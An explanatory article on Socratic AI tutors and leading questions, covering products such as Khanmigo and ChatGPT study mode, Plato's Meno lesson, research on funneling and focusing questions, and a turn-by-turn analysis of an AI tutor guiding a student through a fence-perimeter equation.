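# Socratic AI tutors: guided discovery and leading questions

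## How AI tutors teach by asking questions

An AI tutor is a computer program that helps a person learn through conversation. Most current ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. An LLM normally answers whatever the user asks. A Socratic tutor, human or machine, teaches mainly by asking questions and holds back the answer so that the student has to find it. The name comes from Socrates, who questions an enslaved boy about the size of a square in Plato's dialogue *Meno*. Since 2023, Khan Academy, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released tutors of this kind.

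A good question can make a student think, but a series of easy questions can lead the student to an answer that the tutor chose beforehand and that the student does not understand. These two kinds of questioning can look similar to an observer, and most research on Socratic AI tutors relates in some way to telling them apart.

### From language model to tutor

An LLM writes its reply one small piece at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, then train it to follow instructions and give correct, useful replies. The second stage works against tutoring because a good tutor often holds back the solution and asks about the student's mistake. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, that a model trained to be correct tends to give the whole solution.

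The easiest way to get a model to ask questions instead of giving answers is to write a prompt. *Prompt Engineering a Lesson Plan*, from Khan Academy, describes a prompt as written instructions that tell the model how to act. The developer puts it before the conversation, usually where the student does not see it. A basic tutoring prompt contains the problem, the correct answer (often with worked steps), an instruction to ask questions or give hints without revealing the answer, and a limit, such as three failed attempts, after which the tutor explains the step and moves on. Without a limit, a student who is truly stuck can get question after question. According to DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, the prompt for its tutor, Khanmigo, tells the model to ask what the student knows about the problem and perhaps to offer a next step, but never the answer.

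A prompt is easy to change, which is both an advantage and a weakness. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company built its tutor with "custom system instructions" so that it could revise them quickly as students reacted, and it accepted some inconsistent behavior and mistakes in return. At Dartmouth College, users of the campus chatbot can open and rewrite the study mode's instructions, as Dartmouth's *What is Study Mode and how do I use it?* explains.

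A tutor that must not give the correct answer still needs to have it, so that it can judge the student's work. According to Khan Academy's *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, staff reviewed a large set of conversations by hand and found that Khanmigo was more accurate when it had human-written steps, hints and solutions to draw on before it calculated anything. But a solution in the model's working text can slip into its reply. This is called answer leakage, where the tutor states the answer, or a key step, that the student was meant to find. Khanmigo has a separate "math agent" that checks calculations out of the student's view, and it used to work out the remaining steps of the problem as well. When Khan Academy limited it to the math the student had already done, cases of giving the answer away fell by half, and accuracy held steady.

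Heymans (2025), in *Guided Learning in Gemini*, writes that better prompts alone did not produce a meaningful learning tool, so Google trained LearnLM, a family of models for teaching, and later built its abilities into the Gemini models. She gives no figures comparing prompting with training. OpenAI said in 2025 that it also planned to train tutoring behavior into its main models. But Adak and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model on tutoring dialogues made its factual accuracy and reasoning worse.

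### One turn of the conversation

Suppose a student solving −4(x − 3) = 20 writes −4x − 12 = 20 as the next line. The correct line is −4x + 12 = 20, because −4 times −3 is +12, so the solution is x = −2.

The tutor first has to work out why the student got the sign of the 12 wrong. The student may have slipped, may have copied the minus sign from inside the bracket, or may believe that a negative times a negative is negative. The tutor can't tell which from that line alone.

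Next the tutor chooses a question. "What is −4 times −3?" points to the mistake, and the student can fix the line with one multiplication. "How did you get the −12?" brings out the student's reasoning without revealing the mistake, though a student who has no idea may not answer. The tutor could also have the student substitute x = 0 into both lines. The left side of the original comes to 12 and the left side of the student's version to −12, so the student learns that something is wrong but not where.

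The tutor then uses the student's reply as new evidence about the error and repeats the cycle until the student gets the line right or reaches the limit.

Adak and colleagues call this cycle the tutoring loop. They coded 88 studies of LLM tutors and found that 20 included an explicit estimate of what the student knew. Only nine combined such an estimate with help chosen to match it, an explicit teaching policy and a measured outcome. Without an explicit estimate, the model writes its question directly from the conversation, which makes it hard to check which error, if any, the question was meant to address.

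The cycle can fail at the start. In *Khanmigo Doesn't Love Kids*, Meyer complained that an early version of Khanmigo did not respond to the student's own answer at all. His example was a graph on which the student had the right intercept and the wrong slope. Teachers who saw it addressed the slope at once. One told the student to go up 3 and right 2, and another asked how the student could verify the slope. Meyer inferred that Khan Academy was leaving the student's answer out of the prompt, which he thought would be easy to fix.

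Teaching by asking questions can also fail when the tutor misjudges the student's work. A talk at the 2024 AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for software developers, compared two conversations in which a student had multiplied out a −4 incorrectly. ChatGPT praised the faulty step, while Khanmigo flagged it, went back and asked a guiding question. One example chosen for a talk is weak evidence of how often either response occurred, and models have improved a great deal since. But it shows that a tutor able to solve a problem can still approve a wrong step.

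### The main products

Khanmigo came first, in 2023. It is built into Khan Academy's practice exercises, so it automatically receives the problem the student is working on. In the original design, students had to notice that they needed help and ask for it, and only around 15% of those with access used it, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*. A redesign, due in all partner school districts in summer 2026, has the tutor offer help unasked and gives different support before and after an attempt. The founder, Sal Khan, writes in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the redesign also prompts students to explain how they reached an answer, and he concedes that the first version changed learning less than many had hoped. A large trial found no benefit from Khanmigo beyond that of Khan Academy's practice alone, Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get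 answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*. Since the start of the 2026 school year, Khanmigo has also been able to ask questions visually by drawing a diagram, letting the student drag a line segment and responding to where it ends up, according to Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice*.

The other three are modes inside general chatbots.

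Anthropic launched learning mode for its chatbot Claude on April 2, 2025, at first for universities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) gives sample questions such as "How would you approach this problem?" and "What evidence supports your conclusion?" In August, the company opened the mode to all users through a menu of conversation styles, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Salman's *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study*, a guide for Northeastern University students, still describes the mode as asking questions instead of immediately giving solutions.

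OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT on July 29, 2025. At launch, ChatGPT reminded students who demanded the answer that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). As of late October 2026, OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* lists questions the mode can ask about what the student already knows, where the student got stuck and what step to try next, but says it sometimes gives a direct answer. Parents can schedule study mode for a teenager's account, and some universities can require it, but neither setting covers custom chatbots or project folders. Other users can turn it off by deleting one word from the message box.

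Google introduced Guided Learning in its Gemini chatbot on August 6, 2025. It breaks a problem into steps and asks what Heymans calls probing and open-ended questions. Students turn it on with a button in the Gemini app (Google, *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*). *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced on November 3, 2026, that Google was bringing it to Search and to Google Classroom, its software for schools. According to *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026), the Classroom launch is worldwide, while the Search version begins as a pilot in selected US schools.

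A student using any of these three chatbots therefore usually has easy access to the ordinary version that gives answers, and has to choose the one that asks questions.

### Older ideas behind the method

People tried to write down the rules of questioning long before LLMs. The cognitive scientists Allan Collins and Albert Stevens studied transcripts of teachers who taught by inquiry and published a theory of the method in 1981. They listed ten strategies, including choosing counterexamples, trapping students into a wrong prediction and following a student's idea until it leads to a contradiction. They also described how such teachers deal with errors before omissions, earlier steps before later ones, and shorter fixes before longer ones. AutoTutor, which Graesser and colleagues described in the early 2000s, was a program that taught by asking questions in conversation. Adak and colleagues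 write that it worked well, but people had to write every teaching move, piece of subject knowledge and feedback rule by hand. An LLM removes that labor, which also means that no teacher has read the tutor's questions before a student does.

Scaffolding, an idea from education research, helps explain what the questions are supposed to do. It is temporary help that lets a student do a task they can't yet do alone, and the helper withdraws it as the student's skill grows. On problems like the equation above, a tutor might ask about the sign on the first, ask only for a check on the next, and stay silent on the third.

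Guided discovery is teaching in which students work out an idea themselves with planned help, such as hints, questions or structured tasks. For example, a teacher might have the class tear the corners off paper triangles and fit them together along a ruler to find that the angles add up to 180 degrees. The psychologist Jerome Bruner, who championed discovery in the 1960s, cautioned even then that students need some basic knowledge before they can discover anything. Guided discovery covers everything between pure discovery, in which students get little or no help, and simply telling them the answer, so lessons described this way can differ in how much students have to work out.

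### How researchers measure learning

Students who choose to use a tutor may be more motivated, or more desperate, than those who don't, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the tutor's effect. A randomized trial assigns the tutor by chance. With enough students, the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference larger than chance would produce is due to the tutor. Researchers often randomize whole classes or schools, called clusters, because students in the same room share teachers and talk to each other. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a clustered trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. What the comparison group receives matters as much as random assignment, because a tutor can be better than no help but no better than a worked solution.

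Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers express the result in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average:

effect = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) ÷ SD

If the group using the tutor averages 63 points, the comparison group averages 60, and the standard deviation (SD) is 15, the effect is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile.

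A test of what a student has learned has to take place without the tutor, since otherwise it measures what student and tutor can do together. Khan Academy tracks "next-item correctness", meaning whether a student gets the next problem on the same skill right, in the same session, without help from its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent work raised this measure by 3.4% across 608,000 tutoring conversations. The experiment compared two versions of Khanmigo, so it is useful for improving the product but cannot show how either version compares with having no tutor.

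It also tests a student within minutes, on a near copy of the practice problem. Applying what one has learned to new problems is called transfer. Solving −5(x − 2) = 30 after the earlier equation would be near transfer, because the problems resemble each other. Far transfer would be setting up and solving an equation from a story about a falling bank balance, where the student has to choose a method without a cue. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies, of which 77 judged the quality of the tutoring and 34 measured some later outcome for the learner or the task. They found much less evidence on transfer or on what students remember after a delay.

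Suppose a student is solving −4(x − 3) = 20. The tutor asks what −4 times −3 is, and the student says 12. The tutor asks what is left on the right after taking 12 from 20, and the student says 8. The tutor then asks for 8 divided by −4, and the student says −2, which is correct. The tutor never stated the answer and the student made no mistakes, but the tutor chose every step and the student only did the arithmetic. A student who doesn't understand how to multiply out a bracket could have given the same three replies as one who does. Giving each of them a new equation to solve without the tutor would tell them apart.

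## What makes a question leading

A student who correctly answers three questions about one equation may still be unable to solve the next one. Readers of Plato have raised the same doubt about the famous lesson taught through questions in the *Meno*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC.

### The boy and the square

Meno, a wealthy young man visiting Athens, argues that nobody can go looking for knowledge, because people who know a thing have no need to look for it and people who don't know it wouldn't recognize it if they found it. Socrates answers that the soul learned everything before this life, so learning is really remembering. To prove it, he calls over one of Meno's attendants, who was born in the household and has never studied geometry. English versions often call him a boy, but the Greek word for him can mean a boy or a slave of any age, as Stone (2010) notes in *On the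 Teaching of Virtue in Plato's Meno*.

Perseus, Tufts University's online library of classical texts, has most of the lesson in W. R. M. Lamb's translation. Socrates draws a square in the sand with sides two feet long, and the boy agrees that its area is four square feet. Socrates then asks how long the side would be for a square with twice the area, eight square feet. The boy says the side would be twice as long. Socrates draws a square with four-foot sides and has him count the original squares inside it. There are four, so its area is sixteen square feet. The right length must therefore be between two and four feet, and the boy tries three. That gives nine square feet, so he is wrong again and admits that he doesn't know.

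Socrates now puts four of the original squares together to make one large square. He draws a diagonal across each of the four so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. He asks how big the tilted square is, and the boy doesn't understand. So Socrates asks whether each diagonal cuts its small square in half, which it does. The tilted square contains four of those halves and the original square contains two, so the tilted one is twice as big, or eight square feet. When Socrates asks which line it is built on, the boy points to the diagonal.

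While questioning the boy, Socrates tells Meno, "I am not teaching the boy anything, but merely asking him each time." The philosopher Bertrand Russell disagreed, writing that Socrates has to ask "leading questions which any judge would disallow" (quoted in Tomin, 2016, *Bertrand Russell on the Theory of Recollection in Plato’s Phaedo and Meno*).

In *A Kinder, Gentler Socrates*, Fernandez (1994) counts 50 questions that Socrates asks the boy in Plato's *Meno*. Of these, 36 need only a yes or a no, nine need some counting or calculation, and one asks for an estimate. Only four ask for the boy's own view, and Socrates never asks why he holds it. The boy asks no questions. Fernandez also thinks that Socrates confuses the boy more than necessary. When the boy claims that a square with twice the area has twice the side, Socrates shows him that a square with twice the side has four times the area.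 That refutes the claim only if the boy can reverse the reasoning, and Socrates doesn't check that he can. Later Socrates asks for the exact length of the doubled square's side, 2√2 feet (about 2.83), which no whole number or fraction can express.

Most defenders of the lesson grant that the questions lead. According to *Plato: Meno* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates shows the boy the answer in the form of a question, but the boy still has to work through the reasoning and see that the answer follows from things he already believed. In *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, her notes for a philosophy course at MIT, Haslanger gives two replies to the charge that Socrates supplied the answers. The first is that Socrates offered options and the boy judged for himself which were correct. The second is that two people who both lacked the solution could have had much the same conversation,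 so the boy didn't need to rely on anyone's authority. Stone goes further and calls leading questions the normal and only effective way to teach mathematics. He notes that a textbook exercise asking students to prove a theorem already implies that the theorem is true.

The boy came up with the wrong answers himself, as the defenders say, but the right one came from Socrates, as the critics say. Nobody led the boy to four feet. He guessed three feet after Socrates had narrowed the range, but it was still his own guess. The diagonal was entirely Socrates' idea, and the boy only checked it by counting halves. Checking a solution is real mathematical work, but it is much easier than finding one. Haslanger's two ignorant people would have had to think of drawing the diagonal themselves, which the boy never did.

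In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates tells Meno that the boy's opinions have only just been stirred up, "like a dream", not that the boy now knows the answer. He says the boy will understand exactly if people keep asking him the same things in different forms.

Researchers in Buenos Aires have tried the lesson on modern students. In *From ancient Greece to modern education*, Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011) took participants through every question, including the one about the diagonal, and then asked them to double a square of another size. Almost half failed. In *Producing or reproducing reasoning?*, Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman (2017) turned the dialogue into a 40-minute class for 41 teenagers at a science camp, who wrote down an answer to each of 23 questions. A comparison group of 40 teenagers, at a camp held a week apart, did a quiet activity instead. The researchers excluded the nine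 students who couldn't answer the lesson's last question. Of the rest, 57% could double a square immediately afterwards, while none of the comparison group could.

So the lesson taught something, but to fewer than half of the class if the nine count as failures. The students who followed it to the end and then couldn't double the square showed almost no detectable gain. On other problems that called for the diagonal, they got 17% right, against 11% in the comparison group (a gap that chance could easily produce) and 63% among the students who had succeeded. If the test had ended with the dialogue, 78% of the class would have passed. The teacher in this version couldn't respond to individual students, so the study tests Socrates' script more than his skill. Even so, it shows that students can give the same correct replies to the same questions and differ greatly in how much they understand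 afterward.

### From the courtroom to the classroom

Russell's joke about the judge relies on the legal definition of a leading question, a question that suggests the answer the questioner wants. "The car was red, wasn't it?" is leading, unlike "What color was the car?" In US federal courts, Rule 611(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally keeps lawyers from asking their own witnesses leading questions, so that testimony reflects the witness's memory rather than the lawyer's version. Lawyers may ordinarily ask the other side's witnesses leading questions. A yes-or-no question such as "Did you see a car?" isn't leading if it doesn't suggest which answer the lawyer wants.

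In teaching, a leading question is one that suggests its own answer, so that a student can reply correctly without understanding. The correct reply then misleads the teacher, who takes it as a sign that the student did the thinking. Unlike a witness, who already has the memory a lawyer is asking about, a student often doesn't have the answer yet, so a teacher can't leave out every hint. Whether a question is leading therefore depends on how much of the answer its wording supplies.

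The French mathematics educator Guy Brousseau explained why even a good teacher might ask leading questions. He called the pattern the Topaze effect, after Marcel Pagnol's play *Topaze* (1928). In the opening scene, the schoolmaster Topaze dictates a sentence about sheep, *des moutons*, to a weak pupil, who leaves out the silent *s* that marks the plural. Topaze can't bring himself to say "add an *s*", so he repeats the word, pronouncing the *s* louder each time, until the pupil could write it by ear without using any grammar. In the Topaze effect, the teacher keeps the expected answer fixed and makes the question easier until the student can produce that answer without the knowledge the exercise was supposed to teach. Both have a reason to accept an answer reached this way, because the student is expected to answer and the teacher is expected to get answers.

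In the late 1970s, the German mathematics educator Heinrich Bauersfeld described a pattern of conversation called the funnel. A student gets a question wrong or says nothing. The teacher asks something narrower, the student fails again, and the teacher narrows the question further. In the end the teacher is only waiting for a particular word or number, and when it comes, the class moves on as if the student had solved the original problem.

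In 1998, the American researcher Terry Wood contrasted funneling with another pattern, which Wood named focusing. *Questioning Our Patterns of Questioning* (Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle, 2005) explained the two patterns to teachers. In funneling, the teacher asks a series of questions that leads students through a procedure or to an end the teacher has in mind, and only the teacher's reasoning is made explicit. In focusing, the teacher asks students to explain or extend what they have said, even when it differs from how the teacher would have solved the problem.

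One example of funneling comes from an eighth-grade class. A line passes through the points (0, 0) and (4, 1), and the teacher asks for its slope, which is the rise divided by the run, or 1 ÷ 4. Nobody answers. The teacher asks for the rise while pointing out that the line goes from 0 up to 1, and the students say 1. The teacher asks for the run in the same way, and they say 4. The teacher then asks, "So the slope is...?" and the students and teacher say 0.25 together. Students could read the numbers off the teacher's sentences without knowing what a slope is. Wood explains that such students only have to respond to "surface linguistic patterns".

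In the focusing example, from another class, students had to find where a line crosses the vertical axis, given its slope (1.5) and one point on it (5, 9.5). A girl named Becky had an unusual method. She would enter y = 1.5x in her graphing calculator, knowing it was the wrong line, and look up the value at x = 5, which is 7.5. The correct line is 2 higher at that point, so it crosses the axis at 2. The teacher didn't follow at first and said so. She had Becky go through the steps again, checked that Becky really meant to enter an equation she knew was wrong, and repeated the method back to check her own understanding.

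Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle also rewrote the slope lesson as they thought it should have gone. After the silence, the teacher asks what the word "slope" makes the students think of. One says the angle of a line, another remembers measuring two flights of stairs at school, and the class works out that steepness is how far up divided by how far back. When they return to the original problem, some students say 1/4 and others say 4. One of them settles it by arguing that a slope of 4 would be steeper than the stairs, and this line is flatter. The conversation is invented and its students are very cooperative, so it illustrates focusing better than it shows that focusing works. The teacher also asks at least one plainly leading question ("Is this right?") after laying out the whole comparison herself, and the class says yes.

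So leading describes a single question, while funneling and focusing describe a series of them. One leading question doesn't turn a conversation into a funnel, and a tutor can funnel a student without asking any leading questions. In the −4(x − 3) = 20 example, none of the three questions hinted at its own answer, but the tutor funneled the student by choosing every step.

### Five questions about a gate

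In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) built an AI tutor for problems about fences. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing to enclose a rectangular yard with sides of length x and y. One of the x sides has a 10-foot gate, which needs no fence. What equation connects x and y?

The distance around the whole yard is 2x + 2y. The gate saves 10 feet, and the fence that remains has to add up to 500, so the answer is

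2x + 2y − 10 = 500

Suppose a student writes x + 2y = 500, which would be right if the gate took up an entire side. Here are five things a tutor might ask, from the most open to the one that gives the answer away:

1. "How did you get your equation?" Nothing here points to the mistake. The student might explain that the gate side needs no fence, and then the tutor knows exactly what went wrong. Or the student might say "I don't know".
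2. "Which part of your equation shows the gate?" This draws attention to the gate without saying that anything is wrong with it. The student has to notice that the gate has swallowed a whole x.
3. "How much fence does the side with the gate need?" The tutor has now found the trouble spot for the student, who must still come up with x − 10.
4. "Does the gate take up the whole side, or only 10 feet of it?" The student picks one of two answers, and the problem itself says that the gate is 10 feet wide.
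5. "So we take 10 feet off the full perimeter and get 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, don't we?" The student only has to say yes.

A rough test of whether a question is leading is whether someone who had never seen the problem could answer it from the wording. Such a person would correctly answer yes to the last question. In the fourth, the word "only" is a decent clue. The third can't be answered from its wording, even though it has just one correct answer.

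The list runs from most to least open, and more open isn't always better. "How did you get your equation?" doesn't help a student who guessed. But the tutor learns less from a correct reply the further down the list the question is. A student who comes up with x − 10 has probably pictured the fence, while one who says "yes" may only be agreeing to be polite.

### One conversation, turn by turn

Asher and colleagues printed a conversation between their tutor and one participant on this problem. The tutor was a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its prompt contained the correct equation and instructions to guide the participant "to the correct answer through a series of scaffolded questions" and not to reveal the answer at that stage. If the participant hadn't found a correct equation after six of the tutor's replies, the prompt changed and the tutor gave the answer.

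The participant begins with x + 2y = 500. The tutor praises the use of x and y, as the problem instructed, and asks what the total perimeter would be if there were no gate. The question is fair and simple, and its wording doesn't contain the answer. But the tutor doesn't ask why the equation has only one x. It has chosen the method, which is to start with the full perimeter and then deal with the gate, and the participant follows that method from here on. The tutor had asked for an expression, but the participant replies with an equation, 2x + 2y = 500, and the tutor doesn't correct this.

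Next the tutor asks how a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing affects the total amount of fence. This is the best question in the conversation. It hints that the total should change, but the participant has to say how. The reply, "we don't need that side so I removed one x", shows that the participant thinks a side with a gate in it needs no fence at all, which the tutor could only have guessed from the first equation.

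The tutor makes weaker use of this discovery. It says that the participant is on the right track in wanting to subtract the gate's opening, but the participant had removed the entire side. The tutor then asks whether the gate takes up the *entire* side or is "just a 10-foot section" of it. The words "entire" and "just" make the right answer nearly obvious. In the same message, the tutor asks how to write the length of that side "if we only subtract the 10-foot opening". This second question includes the answer to the first, so the participant no longer has to choose.

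It's unclear whether the participant understood the problem when they replied "Oh, it'd be 2x+2y-10=500". The tutor had asked only for the length of one side, x − 10, and the participant put the change into the full equation, which suggests understanding. But every piece of that equation was already on the screen. The participant had written 2x + 2y = 500 two replies earlier, and the tutor had just said to subtract 10. A person could combine the two without seeing why the gate doesn't remove a side. The "Oh" could mean that the participant had just seen their mistake, or only that they now knew what the tutor wanted.

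The tutor could have found out by asking, but its prompt told it to explain and to ask nothing further, so it congratulates the participant and explains why the equation is correct. As a result, only the tutor gives the full reasoning. Asking "Why do we take off 10 and not x?" would have made the participant do the reasoning, as would a new problem. The test after the session included a problem with a 12-foot gate on an x side and an 8-foot gate on a y side, which a person who still believed that a gate removes a side would get wrong. On the three test questions closest to the practice, participants with this tutor did somewhat better than those who had read explanations, which suggests that at least some of them understood more than the tutor had told them.

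The tutor could also have exposed the mistake without hinting at the answer, as Socrates did when he drew the sixteen-foot square, by asking the participant to try some numbers. With x = 100, the equation x + 2y = 500 gives y = 200. The four sides of that yard need 100, 90, 200 and 200 feet of fence, 590 in total, which is 90 more than the daycare has. The participant would know that the equation was wrong but would still have to work out why.

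### Getting through by guessing

Questions that offer a choice have a further problem when the tutor says whether each reply is right. Suppose there are two options and a student picks one at random. Half the time the first pick is correct. The other half of the time the tutor says no, and the student picks the one that is left. On average this takes

½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 tries

If a tutor breaks a problem into three steps of this kind, a student who understands nothing will reach the correct answer in about 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 replies on average, and in six at most. A student who picks up on the wording will be quicker. If words like "just" give away the right option nine times out of ten, the average falls to 1.1 tries per step, or 3.3 replies in all.

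This example illustrates why a record of the conversation can be deceptive, though it doesn't measure what students do. The record would contain a wrong turn or two, some encouragement, a correction and a correct final answer, as would a record of real learning. Offering more options helps a little, since a guesser with four options needs 2.5 tries per step on average. Asking the student to write something helps much more, because there is no list of options to work through.

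### Where the label doesn't fit

Whether a tutor can accept a route it didn't plan is a better test of leading than whether its question has a known answer. Nearly all mathematics teaching would be leading by the second test, which would make the word useless. The class in Becky's example had a problem with one right answer, but her teacher was still focusing, because she followed Becky's method to get there. A student could write the gate equation as x + (x − 10) + 2y = 500, adding up the sides one at a time, or as 2x + 2y = 510. Both are correct, and Asher and colleagues gave full credit for any equivalent form. A tutor that responded to the first equation by steering the student back to "the full perimeter, minus the gate" would be funneling, even if its questions sounded open.

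Narrow questions also have a proper use with students who are stuck. The boy in the *Meno* said he didn't understand the broad question about the size of the tilted square, but he made progress again when Socrates asked whether the diagonals cut the small squares in half. Courts make similar allowances, and the official notes to Rule 611 list children and people who can't remember any more among the witnesses who may need leading questions. Working memory, the amount a person can keep in mind at once, is limited, and Asher and colleagues argue that splitting a problem into smaller questions keeps the load manageable. They expect this to help most when the problem is too hard for the student alone but the student can handle the pieces, and to help little when the problem is easy or the student is so far behind that even the pieces are too hard.

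Narrow questions become a problem when they never stop. Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle allow that even the questions about rise and run could count as scaffolding if the teacher explains why these are the questions to ask about a line and gradually drops them until students ask them on their own. The explanation is needed because students assume that asking questions is simply what teachers do. Nobody can tell from one conversation whether a string of narrow questions is scaffolding or funneling, because that depends on what the tutor does on later problems.

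A question can also lead toward a wrong answer, which is sometimes useful. After the boy's first mistake, Socrates asks whether he still says that the double square comes from the double line, and the boy says he does. In the fence problem, a tutor might ask, "The gate is on an x side, so we can drop one x, right?" A student who only follows cues will agree, but one who understands will object, and the tutor learns more from that objection than from repeated agreement. A trusting student may take the false suggestion as fact, so the tutor has to come back and correct it.

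Leading a student does a different kind of harm in ethics, politics and much of history, where people disagree about the answers. A student led to 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 at least has a true equation and can check it with numbers, but a student led to the view that lying to protect a friend is a form of loyalty has the tutor's opinion and no such check. Broad questions can also be leading. "Why did the Treaty of Versailles cause the Second World War?" invites a long answer in the student's own words, but it assumes that the treaty caused the war, which historians dispute.

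In the last part of the *Meno*, on whether virtue can be taught, Socrates too asks mostly leading questions, and Meno mostly agrees. Marshall (2019), in *Socrates’ defensible devices in Plato’s Meno*, accepts the critics' point that this can stifle independent thought. He writes that students who take over finished arguments are like people following directions blindfolded, who are lost as soon as something blocks the way. But he defends the practice as a start, because Meno isn't yet willing to build his own arguments, so Socrates gives him some. As Socrates leaves, he tells Meno to persuade Anytus, Meno's host, who has been getting angrier throughout the discussion. Meno will then have to defend what he accepted so easily against someone who thinks it is wrong.

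The defense therefore depends on Anytus. A student alone with an AI tutor has no one in his role, unless the tutor later argues the other side or a teacher brings the question back to the class.

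## How teachers and human tutors question students

The lesson in the *Meno*, the class stuck on a slope and the conversation about the gate are single cases, each chosen to make a point. To find out how teachers and tutors normally ask questions, researchers record and transcribe ordinary lessons and tutoring sessions, then label what people say.

### Labeling what teachers say

In *Computationally Identifying Funneling and Focusing Questions in Classroom Discourse*, Alic, Demszky and colleagues (2022) collected 2,348 exchanges in which a fourth- or fifth-grade math teacher replied to a student. The exchanges came from recordings made between 2010 and 2013 with 317 teachers in four New England school districts that served mostly low-income students. Thirteen current and former teachers and other educators with training in classroom observation labeled the exchanges, with at least three people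 labeling each one. They saw the student's remark, the teacher's reply, the two preceding remarks and the lesson topic.

A rater first checked whether the reply was about math, followed up on what the student had just said, and contained a question. "Can you sit down please?" isn't about math, and a question on a new topic isn't a follow-up, so neither counts as funneling or focusing. If the reply passed all three checks, the rater labeled it either funneling or focusing.

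Some of the raters' labels look easy to choose. One student said, "I first got 32 and then I got 48," and the teacher asked, "And how did you find that?" The raters called this focusing. Another student said that 4 minus 2 equals 2. The teacher gave the right number, "Two and eight tenths," and asked whether everybody understood, which the raters called funneling. Other labels are hard to reconcile with the rules. When a student said the class had done 5 times 2, the teacher answered, "No. We did 5 times 1 equals 5, darling." Most raters called that funneling, although it contains no question.

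Raters often disagreed about whether a teacher was funneling or focusing. Across all three labels, the correlation between one rater's scores and the others' averaged 0.62 or 0.64 (the paper gives both), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For funneling against focusing alone, it was only 0.32. Alic and colleagues correctly say that this is in line with widely used ways of rating lessons, but that is not very reassuring. Part of the trouble may be that raters judged one reply at a time, while funneling happens over a series. "What's the rise?" could begin a funnel or be a quick check before an open discussion, and a rater would need to see the next few minutes of the lesson to know which.

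The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to predict the labels. Its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the raters' average on all three labels and 0.44 on funneling against focusing. Both figures are higher than the raters' agreement with each other, but an average of several raters is steadier than any one of them, so the comparison favors the model. Word counts were much weaker predictors. "Why" and "what else" were slightly more common in focusing questions, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.11. The model also tended to miss cases where the teacher asks one student about another's idea. For example, "Is Student A correct?" can be answered yes or no, but the student has to think through a classmate's reasoning first.

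According to *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026), talk-move classifiers detect which move a teacher made but not how well the teacher made it, and they are less accurate in settings unlike the ones they were trained on. A model trained on whole-class elementary school lessons would need retesting before use on a tutoring chat about algebra.

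Alic and colleagues also ran their model over the full set of lessons and compared the results with other measures. Lessons that scored one SD higher on focusing had ratings about 0.39 SD higher for students' part in the reasoning and 0.38 SD higher for students' explanations. These ratings measure nearly the same thing as focusing, since a teacher who asks for explanations tends to get some. Ratings for the overall quality of the math teaching were only 0.07 SD higher. Teachers who scored one SD higher on focusing also had value-added scores 0.124 SD higher. Value-added scores estimate how much a teacher contributes to students' growth on tests after allowing for the students' backgrounds. The link is probably real, but it accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation among the 304 teachers (0.124 squared).

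### How common narrow questions are

Alic and colleagues call funneling the more common pattern but don't report how many exchanges they gave each label. Researchers have mostly counted narrow questions, which are easier to recognize. DeJarnette, Wilke and Hord (2020), in *Categorizing mathematics teachers' questioning*, reviewed 38 studies from nine countries. In one study, middle school math teachers asked students to recall something they already knew in 42% of their questions. In another, trainee teachers asked for higher-order thinking in 4% of their math questions and 18% of their language arts questions.

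*Characterizing Questioning Patterns and Student Engagement Through Contextual Analysis of Real-Time Classroom* (Sharma, Ayinampudi et al., 2026) examined the polls, mostly true or false, that speakers gave during an online orientation for interns in India. Of the 512 polls that tested thinking, 96.8% asked only for knowledge or basic comprehension, as one might expect at an orientation. But in about a tenth of the 512, the speaker restated a point from the talk with a deliberate mistake, such as a changed number. These statements often sounded true, so only someone who had been following would reject them.

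DeJarnette and colleagues conclude that the best-supported questions are probing ones, which ask students to clarify or extend what they just said. A single probing question was rarely enough to bring out a student's reasoning, and teachers usually needed to ask several specific ones in a row. The reviewers also defend narrow questions. Asking a student to justify a claim sometimes stops a discussion, and an easier question restarts it. In the study that counted recall questions, teachers asked about as many whether their students made large or small gains.

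### Learning to ask differently

Teachers can know about focusing questions and still not ask them. Nolan (2019), in *Understanding How Preservice Teachers Use Focusing Questioning Structures*, followed five trainee high school math teachers for a semester while each planned a lesson, tried it on fellow trainees, revised it and taught it to teenagers. All five wanted lessons built around students' thinking, but only one, Beth, mostly asked focusing questions. She would ask an open question, listen, and let students question one another before she spoke again.

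Three others, Gloria, Clara and Elise, usually began the same way but started funneling with what they said next. When a student mentioned negative numbers in a practice interview, Gloria replied that she was glad, "because we can't have negative numbers, right?" She had guessed what the student was thinking, put it in her own words and asked for agreement. Elise asked why a half turn clockwise ends up in the same place as a half turn counterclockwise. The student correctly connected it to a straight line, but Elise had wanted to hear about half a circle, so she supplied that herself. Clara felt at the end of her lesson that she had rushed the class and done most of the thinking for them.

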